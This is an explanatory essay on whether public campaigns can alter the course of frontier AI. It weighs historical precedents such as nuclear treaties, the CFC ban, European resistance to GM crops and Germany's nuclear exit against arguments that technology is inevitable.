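# Can collective public action change the course of AI? The evidence from nuclear arms control, the fall of the Berlin Wall and international institutions

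## The argument from history and the terms it uses

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to develop more slowly, under tighter limits or not at all often appeal to history. During the Cold War, protesters demanded limits on nuclear weapons, and governments later agreed to several. Most countries never built such weapons. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, only weeks after mass demonstrations in East Germany. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, still sends inspectors to check what states do with their nuclear material. Campaigners reason that if people managed all that, they can also change what happens with AI.

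The dispute is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Developers make these models by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Training takes so much compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips) that few organisations can pay for it. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers, some months behind, make the best models that anyone can download and run. Frontier models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many campaigners worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

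Two more terms are needed to state the argument. Collective public action is coordinated effort by many people outside government, such as protests, petitions, votes, boycotts, strikes and open letters. The trajectory of a technology is the path it takes: what people build, how fast, who builds it and under what limits. The argument then runs:

1. The trajectory of a technology depends partly on human choices.
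2. Large, coordinated public action has changed such choices, even against military and commercial interests.
3. International agreements and institutions have made the resulting restraint last.
4. AI is similar enough to the earlier cases in the respects that matter.
5. So collective public action can change the trajectory of AI.

"Restraint" in the third premise covers any decision to delay, limit, redirect or forgo a technology that people could build. Opponents answer that the profit and military advantage at stake in AI outweigh any pressure the public could apply. Some, such as the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, regard the spread of powerful technologies as close to inevitable.

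### What each historical case is for

Nuclear arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons between states that have them or could build them, is the main evidence that public action can overcome strong interests. Few interests are stronger than a superpower's interest in its own arsenal, yet several agreements followed waves of protest. Non-proliferation, the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the IAEA mostly support the claim that restraint can last. Verification, which means checking whether parties keep an agreement, is meant to help hold governments to their promises after the public mood passes.

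None of these cases can support the fourth premise. Even if the nuclear record shows that the campaigns worked, someone still has to compare nuclear weapons with AI and show that they are alike in the ways that matter to the argument.

The Berlin Wall fits the scheme badly, because East Germans in 1989 were not restraining a technology and no inspectorate had to keep the Wall down afterwards. Their success supports the weaker claim that an order nearly everyone thought permanent can end quickly. Heufers (2026), in *Lessons from the Berlin Wall*, draws roughly that lesson from having been in Berlin at the time. He writes that authoritarian rule depends on millions of people continuing to comply, and that once enough of them stop, "apparently permanent structures can become surprisingly fragile". His subject is government, so applying his mechanism to AI would require identifying whose compliance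 an AI company depends on. Those groups (staff, investors, chip suppliers, paying customers) look rather different from a whole population.

PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), a press release from the German arm of an international campaign for a pause in AI development, reports that about 90 people rallied on 1 November 2026 at the Brandenburg Gate, a few steps from where the Wall stood. The organisers asked for an international agreement against superintelligence and did not mention the Wall. They did draw on the third premise, pointing to a proposal from Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, for an international AI authority modelled on the IAEA.

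### The nuclear record in brief

Five dates come up repeatedly in these debates.

- 1945: The United States tests the first atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August.
- 1963: In the Partial Test Ban Treaty the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They go on testing underground.
- 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The nuclear powers that join promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
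- 1987: In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agree to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check. The United States withdrew in 2019.
- 1991: In the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty the two countries agree to cut their long-range arsenals to 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's own counting rules. The Soviet Union dissolves five months later.

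The first treaty on this list came eighteen years after the first bomb, and every treaty on it restrained a weapon that already existed. People who want to prevent superintelligence are asking for restraint before it exists. The dates also don't show what the public contributed. Lovely (2026) recounts in *Freeze AI!* that an estimated one million people marched in New York in 1982 for a nuclear freeze. The missile treaty came five years later, but the order of events alone can't show that the march helped produce it.

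### The argument in use

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, made the case in the post that launched his campaign group, Evitable, whose name means "avoidable". Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, describes him as having helped to establish the British government's AI Safety Institute and later dismissed many of the field's methods as "silly". In the launch post, Krueger proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, then verify and enforce the arrangement together. He writes that "We've done this for nuclear weapons", and thinks it feasible for AI because AI depends on concentrated supply chains, vast investment and government support.

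That describes the record loosely, because the nuclear powers capped and cut their arsenals but kept the means to build more. Krueger concedes that nuclear capability has continued to spread slowly. He expects the AI case to be easier in one way, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and the will to prevent it could be stronger. He asks how the United States would have reacted if North Korea had been trying to build the world's first nuclear weapon rather than its own first, and he doubts that North Korea would have succeeded.

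That is probably true, but in the example the United States restrains a weak adversary. The United States built the first bomb itself, when no stronger power could forbid it, and American companies now lead in frontier AI. An American movement would have to get its own government to restrain its own industry, which is a different task.

The journalist Garrison Lovely focused on the first premise in a 2025 essay for *The Guardian*. He disputed a remark that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made to the *New York Times* in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." Altman was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Lovely replied that technology comes from deliberate human choices under powerful pressures, that people can shape those pressures, and that "history shows that we've done it before".

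Others also begin by challenging the idea that AI's course is inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, along with the idea that only they can keep the public safe from what they build. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to build and who benefits.

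All of this can be true even if the public has no influence. Lovely's "we" might mean voters, scientists or a dozen officials. AI's trajectory would still depend on human choices if five chief executives decided it among themselves.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave an example of this in March 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification. In his telling, DeepMind was once the only credible project aiming at human-level AI, and it might have grown into something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. Then Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, DeepMind's owner, with the technology. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI. Each group thought it would develop AI more safely, and each new company, Harris says, sped up the race. If he's right, the present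 trajectory was avoidable, but a few founders and funders made the choices that led to it, without any involvement from the public.

Harris also gives evidence that rivals can make lasting agreements, citing the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, Soviet-American work against smallpox and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The water treaty lasted six decades and survived several wars, but India suspended its participation in 2025, so even durable agreements can fail. The treaty and the smallpox campaign support the third premise, because they show that hostile governments can cooperate when both see a reason to. Neither owed much to mass protest, so they don't support the second premise.

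### Possible, likely, publicly caused, desirable

"We can change the course of AI" may mean that change is possible, that it is likely, that the public would cause it, or that it would be good. Each claim needs its own evidence, but campaigners and critics both shift from one to another without saying so.

Historical precedent is best at showing that something is possible. A single good precedent can refute the claim that such things never happen, but it can't show how likely they are. Harris is careful to separate the two, calling a global agreement on uncontrollable AI possible but adding that "none of this is easy and none of this is likely".

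Judgements of the odds can also change quickly. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she founded the campaign group PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. Barely three years later, she writes, Americans rank the danger from AI as more important than abortion or guns. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something is impossible, but it is a change in opinion, and the experts' doubts were partly about whether anyone could carry out a pause. Krueger makes a bolder forecast in his follow-up essay, *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*. He sees only a narrow window between a society too unconcerned to do anything substantial and one so alarmed that scrapping advanced chips looks moderate. This claim about likelihood rests on his reading of how people will react to AI,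 not on the nuclear precedent.

Whether the public causes a change is a question about two probabilities. The counterfactual effect of public action is the chance of an outcome with that action minus its chance without it:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{public action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no public action})$$

A mass movement's effect on an AI treaty is the change it makes in the treaty's chances. If a movement raises the chance from 5% to 15%, the treaty remains unlikely, but the movement has tripled its chances. If it raises the chance from 80% to 81%, the treaty will probably happen and the marchers will probably take credit, even though they made almost no difference. The effect should also vary from place to place. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on earlier protests, remarked that Sweden's government could be expected to listen to protesters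 while Iran's might not, and that opponents of nuclear activity in Kazakhstan were lucky to act while the Soviet Union was loosening its control.

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, may have affected Ronald Reagan, but it can't have contributed to his Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in the way Harris describes. Harris says the film worked through common knowledge, because Americans and Soviets had both watched it and each side knew that the other had. Soviet television didn't show the film until 1987, after the summit in October 1986.

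A reader commenting on Krueger's follow-up essay gives the public a more modest role. The reader, back from meetings at congressional offices in Washington, agrees that disapproval alone won't produce a moratorium (an agreed or imposed halt to an activity, temporary unless stated otherwise), but hopes that public awareness will help educate policymakers and signal that they may act, until enough of them know that the others want to act too. This assumes that most politicians already dislike the risk and are afraid to speak first. The public matters a good deal if that's true, but much less if politicians privately want the race to continue.

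Of these claims, desirability is the one most easily used in place of the others. Krueger writes in the launch post that his cause is just and the truth is on his side, "and that means we can win". One reader replied, "No, it actually doesn't," and was right, because many just causes have lost. Success might also do harm. The same reader warned that rules that hold back the weaker developers first, and leave the strongest free to race, would be worse than no rules. Some people also reject the goal itself. Harris reports that accelerationists ask what right anyone has to forbid discoveries that nobody can foresee, a question that cannot be answered from the history of protest.

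### Delay, limits, redirection and prohibition

The word "stop" hides a similar muddle, because campaigners use it for quite different demands.

Delay here means postponing dangerous AI development. An early case for it, Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), suggested preventing dangerous machines at least until it is clear how dangerous they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, but would let people keep the safe AI they already use. PauseAI Deutschland asks for a pause until safety and democratic control are in place, and says it does not want to abolish today's AI.

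Limits let development continue up to a set level. A rule that kept AI's general capability at about human level would be a limit, as was the 6,000-warhead ceiling of 1991. Redirection changes what a technology is for or how people pursue it, without necessarily reducing the amount. The 1963 treaty was partly a redirection, since it moved the superpowers' testing underground. An essay from the Hoover Institution comes closest to this view of AI. It names Lovely as one of the prophets who set humans against machines, and argues that AI is already widely used and that its meaning will come from the uses people design.

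Permanent prohibition means giving up a technology for good. The 1987 treaty banned a whole class of missile and had no end date, but it lasted only until 2019. An AI example is the bill to ban superintelligence that members of several parties introduced in the British House of Commons in September 2026.

Slogans blur these demands, sometimes usefully. "Freeze AI Now" is the slogan of the *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which Irreplaceable called for 20 October 2026 with partners including Evitable. It doesn't specify how long the freeze should last, so people who want a year's delay and people who want a permanent ban can both use it. Krueger's proposal is hard to place. He says that superintelligence is the wrong thing to build "right now", which sounds like delay, but he also wants governments to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Rebuilding them would take years, regardless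 of what safety researchers had learned in the meantime.

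## Whether the course of a technology can be changed at all

All of these demands, from a year's delay to a permanent ban, assume that people can alter the path a technology takes. Technological determinism is the view that they mostly can't. On this view, technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, for reasons no government or movement controls, and societies adapt afterwards. Scholars of technology mostly use the term as an insult, and hardly anyone defends its crudest form. But subtler forms have serious defenders, and if one of those forms is right about AI, the size of the 1982 marches has little bearing on whether public action can change its course.

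### Completion, competition and proliferation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the most general version in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He calls it the technological completion conjecture. It concerns "important basic capabilities", meaning what technology enables people to do rather than any particular machine. As long as scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively cease, Bostrom conjectures, people will obtain every such capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. In symbols, where $c$ is any capability of that kind and $t$ is a time:

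$$\text{effort continues} \;\Rightarrow\; \forall c\;\exists t:\ \text{people have } c \text{ by time } t$$

If governments cut funding for one line of research, work in other fields still improves instruments and general understanding. Eventually someone finds an indirect way to the same capability, or the neglected route becomes so easy that little effort is enough. Funding decisions can therefore change when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. Bostrom doesn't treat this conjecture as certain. It would be false if some possible technology were too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or if people could develop one but never did. He also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive and whether anyone uses them.

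That account doesn't identify who would insist on building something that everyone else had renounced. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and worked on technological determinism as a doctoral student, points to competition between groups. He observes that scholars who study inventions closely find arguments, dead ends and designs that could easily have been different, while scholars who study centuries find long trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups are describing something real. In his account, a community can ignore a technology, but it needs resources to keep going, and it has neighbours. Once one group gains wealth or strength from the technology, the rest must copy it or lose ground. Speaking in February 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he agreed with the old saying that technology merely opens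 a door, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, gathered gunmakers in one place. By his account, they paid the gunmakers not to make guns, and the country eventually lost the technology. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated its cannon. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors began learning all they could from Western industry.

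Historians would dispute that Japan lost the technology. David Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found guns throughout the countryside, where farmers used them to protect crops from animals. Japan gave up mainly the military development of guns, and it could do so because it was at peace and an invader would have had to cross the sea. Dafoe's mechanism largely survives this correction, since the change still came when a stronger power arrived. His other example, Britain's move from small local power systems to a national grid, fits less well. He dates it to the Second World War, but Parliament authorised the grid in 1926, in peacetime, and cost seems to have been the main reason.

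*The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, describes history as a series of waves. In each wave, technologies built around a new general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, such as electricity, spread around the world. Suleyman counts 24 general-purpose technologies before the present one, and in his view "proliferation is the default" for all of them. The Ottomans held out against the printing press until 1727, Japan shut out foreigners, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but none of these refusals lasted. Modern bans, such as the one on chemical weapons, have also been violated. He considers nuclear weapons a partial exception because they are so hard to build.

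Suleyman gives a further reason in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), which is that inventors lose control of what they make. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping blind people, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. This example shows only that uses are hard to predict. A government that can't foresee how people will use a machine might still be able to stop a factory from making it.

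Suleyman is not consistently a determinist either. His opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". By containment he means the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology. He writes in the same excerpt that decisions made "at the source can still shape outcomes". He wants safety research, regulation and new norms, but he has also written that the option of saying no, or perhaps even of slowing down, "isn't there". It is hard to see how anyone could contain a technology if even slowing it is not an option.

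The bluntest recent argument that the course of technology can't be changed is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which still reaches the bottom when people put barriers in its way. It argues that inventions tend to appear as soon as the necessary earlier discoveries exist, often more than once. Its examples include Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way to smelt aluminium on different continents in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed papers for a telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, had both developed irrigation, street grids, standing armies and taxes.

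This is good evidence that no single inventor matters very much. Without Hall, the world would still have cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to prevent cheap aluminium, so the coincidence can't show what happens when somebody does try. The essay's better evidence on that question is the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within about five years as the software spread over the internet. The company also has a plain interest in the argument, since the essay ends by inviting engineers to come and "help accelerate the inevitable". *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply, rejects total determinism and argues that people can at least choose which technologies to advance first.

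Dafoe takes that idea seriously and gives the seatbelt as an example of a safety device that people could have had ready before the dangerous machine. He doubts that the idea is often practical, because someone has to identify two technically viable paths, which is the kind of knowledge that makes people rich, and then foresee where each leads. Still, he notes that the whole field of AI safety rests on the hope that a little extra effort on one path makes a difference.

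### How long is the long run?

Bostrom's conjecture sets no deadline. It would be equally true whether $t$ in the formula above were next year or the year 3000, so it can't contradict a campaigner who asks for a ten-year delay. Charlie Harrison makes this his main reply to Suleyman in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. He finds it plausible that technologies with large strategic advantages nearly always get built eventually, but asks whether that means in a year, a decade or 300 years. If researchers need time to make advanced AI safe, a short pause might be all that matters.

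Suleyman's examples of failed containment look different when measured this way. The Ottoman Empire did not get an officially licensed press printing in Turkish until nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. (Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul in the 1490s, so the restriction was never total.) Japan kept its old military order for over two hundred years. Both delays were longer than a human lifetime. Barnett and his co-founders also concede that delaying or regulating a technology's use may be possible even where forgoing it is not.

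Delay does get harder to maintain, for the reason Bostrom gave. In Dafoe's account, the main ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough for them to work, and once it was, any doctoral student could experiment. A ban on training large models that left hardware progress alone would need stricter enforcement every year that chips improved. David Krueger's proposal to remove the chips and chip factories as well sounds extreme, but it at least deals with this problem.

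People may also have held back technologies more often than is remembered. Katja Grace's case for slowing AI includes a list of examples, among them vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, has collected similar cases of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people did not pursue despite strong apparent incentives.

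Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, explains why such cases are easy to miss. When a state turns down an important technology because of risk, cost or moral objections, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. Technologies that were never built leave only a few papers in an archive, so a history of technology compiled from what exists will make invention look more inevitable than it was.

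It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count every failed project as a case of deliberate restraint. The Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, had received over $1 billion of American public money when the Senate cut its funding in 1971, after more than thirty environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it. But it also had severe technical problems and rising costs, and Britain and France lost a great deal of money by going ahead with Concorde, their own supersonic airliner. The protesters may only have hastened the end of a project that would have failed anyway.

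### Choosing what to compare AI with

Harrison's deeper objection is that Suleyman compares AI with the wrong things. AI may well be a general-purpose technology like electricity, which makes electricity a good guide to AI's economic effects, but not necessarily to how hard AI is to restrain. To judge that, Harrison proposes looking for cases with similar drivers, which for frontier AI are a few very rich companies and rivalry between states. The motives for restraint should also be similar, which for groups such as PauseAI means fear of a future catastrophe more than fear of losing a job. He also requires that public campaigning might have played some part, since otherwise the case can't show whether campaigning works.

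He overstates the difference between who drove earlier technologies and who drives AI. Large companies electrified the United States, and the Pentagon paid for the beginnings of the internet. Still, he is right that "there was no paleolithic Sam Altman", and lone tinkerers did much of the early work on electricity and the telephone. His criteria are also sensible. To judge whether a government can stop a handful of companies, we should look at times when governments tried to, which excludes cases such as the domestication of the horse.

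Barnett and his co-founders propose a rival criterion. They think societies easily give up a technology when something else does the job about as well for about the same price, and that the true test is whether they can give up one that has no substitute and offers a quick, overwhelming advantage. They apply this to nuclear power, which competes with coal and gas. Human cloning is harder for them to explain, because it has no substitute and the world has still left it alone. They answer that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

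Harrison spent only a few hours on each of his historical examples and asked readers to correct him, so the four cases below, all civilian, need checking against more careful work.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any damage. A few chemical firms controlled production, and DuPont, the largest, made roughly a quarter of the world's supply.

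The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned for a ban on CFC spray cans within months, and the press covered the issue. Shoppers switched to pumps and roll-ons. Richard Benedick, who later led the American treaty negotiators, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the American market for CFC sprays had fallen by nearly two-thirds before any national ban took effect. Federal agencies proposed a ban in 1977, the date Harrison gives, and issued it in 1978. The ban did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production had returned to near its earlier peak.

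In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their CFC production and use by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to end both. In Britain, Friends of the Earth had meanwhile organised a boycott of aerosols, and the industry dropped its opposition to regulation.

The rival explanation is economic self-interest. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont came to support international limits because it expected to profit from the substitutes. It was better placed than its competitors to make them, and customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while cheap CFCs stayed legal. The United States also stood to gain. Harrison cites American benefits of $3.5 trillion, against $21 billion in costs, from carrying out the protocol alone, but the $3.5 trillion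 assumes that other countries joined in. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) puts the benefit of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion, which is still an overwhelming reason to act.

But DuPont's interest depended partly on the campaign. The company cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again, partly because the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 and won a legal deadline for a decision. So campaigners helped create the conditions in which DuPont, the largest producer, changed sides. In the 1980s, though, they relied more on legal action than on mass action, and they could point to a measured hole in the ozone layer. As Harrison acknowledges, no company is waiting to sell a profitable replacement for frontier AI.

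### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops had no equivalent of the ozone hole as evidence of harm. When American soybeans engineered to survive a weedkiller began arriving in European ports in 1996, nobody could point to a victim. Monsanto and its competitors expected a very large market and spent heavily to defend it. According to Harrison, biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign.

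Two unrelated events had unsettled the public. In March 1996 the British government admitted a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness, after years of assurances that beef was safe. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Greenpeace blocked shipments, activists tore up trial fields, and farmers, consumer groups and churches joined in. Harrison observes that these opponents talked less about risk than about injustice, and made a villain of Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals in the European Union, which had already stopped granting them in practice.

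Harrison dates this unofficial moratorium from 1999 to 2002, but approvals didn't resume until 2004. Even now, European farmers grow GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, supports the view that the campaign mattered and gives a reason for its influence. European supermarkets competed fiercely and sold food under their own names, so activists could frighten one chain and expect the others to follow. Seed companies were much harder to embarrass. Graff and Zilberman (2004), in *Explaining Europe's Resistance to Agricultural Biotechnology*, focus instead on commercial interests. Europe's big chemical companies were strong in pesticides and behind in biotechnology, so they had less reason to fight for crops that would have helped their American rivals. Both accounts can be true, and a campaign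 is likely to get further when the industry it opposes is divided.

European public action kept GM crops out of European fields and GM food off European shelves, but it hardly slowed the technology elsewhere. Europe went on importing GM soy to feed its animals, and farmers in the Americas planted more every year. The restrictions were enough for people who didn't want to eat GM food, but regional limits like these would be no use against a danger that crosses borders.

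### German nuclear power

German opposition to nuclear power goes back to the 1970s, when thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl and prevented its construction. The Green party grew partly out of that movement. In 1998 it entered the national government with the Social Democrats, and the two parties passed a law to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's coalition undid much of this in 2010 by letting the plants run for longer. Harrison estimates that this change was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the operators.

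The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline for three months and set up an ethics commission. Around 250,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power on 26 March. The next day, in Baden-Württemberg, the Greens won enough votes to lead a German state government for the first time. By the end of June parliament voted by a huge majority to close every nuclear plant by the end of 2022. The last three stayed open a few months longer because of the gas shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and closed on 15 April 2023.

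The protests of March 2011 explain at most part of Germany's nuclear exit. The exit was already law in 2002, and Merkel more or less returned to it. Her first shutdown order also came before the biggest marches. But politicians who reverse themselves in three days, as she did, have usually been worrying about the issue for some time, and forty years of campaigning had produced the Greens, a rival party she had reason to worry about.

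*Comparing Electricity Transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko, Jewell and colleagues, 2017) gives the protesters less credit in explaining why Germany and Japan diverged after following similar energy paths until about 1990. Japan had faster-growing electricity demand and worried more about secure supplies. In Germany, nuclear power stagnated while coal and later wind competed with it, so the industry was already weak when the protesters finally beat it. Harrison also wrongly lists Italy among the countries that never introduced nuclear power. Italy had working plants and closed them after a referendum in 1987, which makes it a better example for his purposes.

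Germany did at least hold to its decision under pressure, closing the plants despite higher risks to its energy supply. Belgium postponed its own closures after the invasion, and France invested more in nuclear power. So countries can resist the competition Dafoe describes for a decade, at least when they are friendly neighbours who can sell each other electricity.

### Two cancelled geoengineering experiments

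Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. Two university projects tried to run outdoor experiments for this research, but neither made a flight.

SPICE, a British project, planned in 2011 to pump a small amount of water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above an airfield. The researchers postponed the test that September to allow more discussion. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, then published an open letter against it, which more than fifty groups eventually signed. The team cancelled the test the following spring. Its leader, Matthew Watson, cited a conflict of interest, because people involved in the project had applied for a patent on a similar balloon. Stilgoe (2015), in *Experiment Earth*, also treats the cancellation as the team's own decision. The researchers had expected opposition, which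 may have made them more cautious, but the letter came too late to explain the postponement.

Harvard's SCoPEx project is the stronger case for campaigners. In 2021 the team wanted to test its balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups wrote a letter asking for the flight to be cancelled. (Harrison dates the letter to 2022, which must be a misprint.) About five weeks later the project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison thinks the campaign raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points, his highest estimate for any of these four technologies. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), several of whom sat on that committee,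 argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that even small tests need outside oversight.

Almost no money was at stake in either project. A university with a reputation to protect and an advisory committee to consult is about the easiest target a campaign could have. Harrison concludes that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading work. Research on cooling the climate has also begun to move out of universities. In 2025 a British government research agency announced about £57 million for such work, including some small outdoor experiments, and a private company called Stardust raised $60 million.

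### What kind of technology people can give up

Together, these cases refute the claim that people never turn down a profitable technology. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Barnett and his co-founders make, because all four technologies were relatively easy to turn down. DuPont could sell other chemicals, European farmers could plant ordinary seed, Germans could burn coal, and geoengineering offered nobody a quick advantage.

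The line is less solid than it looks, though. Looking back at a technology that people gave up, we can always find that it had a substitute or that its benefits were slow, which would make the theory true by definition. Whether a substitute exists can also depend on whether companies expect a ban. DuPont worked on substitutes when it expected one and stopped when it didn't. Whether AI has a substitute depends on which AI is meant. There may be none for frontier models in general. For superintelligence, the substitute could be the weaker AI that people already have, which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let them keep. A company or country would have to be persuaded that the weaker AI was good enough and that its rivals weren't secretly building superintelligence.

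Mikhail, a reader of Harrison's essay, rejected the comparison partly because no earlier movement had faced corporations ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and partly because policymakers had not seen any of the earlier technologies as uniquely important for competitiveness. Harrison replied that companies don't necessarily spend as much as they could, and that the German operators had about €73 billion in profits to defend. The German case does show that large sums don't guarantee victory, but the operators had been losing the public argument for decades before they lost the money. Harrison thought Mikhail had overstated the point about competitiveness, but agreed that AI matters more strategically than the earlier technologies did.

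### Stopping the wrong thing

Several readers objected more fundamentally that some of these movements were wrong. One, who broadly supports nuclear power, GM crops and geoengineering, concluded that AI campaigners should copy the movements' tactics and ignore their goals. That is reasonable advice about tactics, but it doesn't address what the record implies about public judgement.

Germany's exit from nuclear power probably killed people. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated how German power stations would have run if the reactors closed after 2011 had stayed open. It found that coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution caused around 1,100 additional deaths a year. The model can be disputed, and the result would have been different if the government had closed its coal plants first.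 But it's hard to argue that the reactors would have killed a comparable number of Germans.

The evidence on GM crops is more mixed. The American National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no sign that food from these crops was less safe than other food. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of delays to a rice engineered to provide vitamin A. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have answered that the rice was late mostly because it yielded poorly in trials, which would make activists less to blame. Many European objections were about corporate power over farming, which a safety review could not settle.

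Campaigners against CFCs were right when they had only a hypothesis, which industry called speculation. The public can therefore be right to act before the damage appears. But it can also be just as confident when it is wrong, and still win. Good and bad causes succeeded in the same way, because frightened supermarkets and nervous coalition partners respond to pressure whether or not the science is sound.

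Mikhail feared that politicians would hear only that the public dislikes AI, and would restrict useful systems while leaving the dangerous research alone. He wanted campaigners to direct politicians to scientists who could explain the technical reasons for concern. The ozone campaign did something like this, but the GM campaign did not. Harrison thinks the GM campaign is the closest match to AI, because strong profits were at stake and no disaster had occurred.

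### Dropping a product and restraining a field

Organisations already abandon AI systems fairly often, though this may not show that AI's course can change. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why they do it. They searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases, from 2016 to 2025, in which an organisation abandoned a system. Because news reports tend to cover systems already in use, they also surveyed people who build or manage AI, and learned of 12 more abandoned projects from 28 respondents.

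In the incident database, ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases, most often over discrimination or privacy, and about half involved pressure from outsiders such as angry users, expert critics or journalists. Legal concerns played a part in about 40 per cent. In 85 per cent of cases, the organisation had deployed the system before abandoning it. The survey respondents, by contrast, mostly blamed data they couldn't label, models that didn't perform, too little money or staff, and managers who changed their minds, and few mentioned ethics.

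Both samples are biased. One comes from a database of scandals, so it overrepresents them, and the other has only twelve projects, all from volunteers, so it can't represent an industry. The difference between them is still plausible, because the public can only put pressure on systems it has heard of, and most abandoned projects are dropped before then. Chappidi and Singh also suspect that some projects that seem to have been abandoned for ethical reasons were dropped because of cost. When Stanford researchers took down the public demonstration of Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for producing misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the expense of running it.

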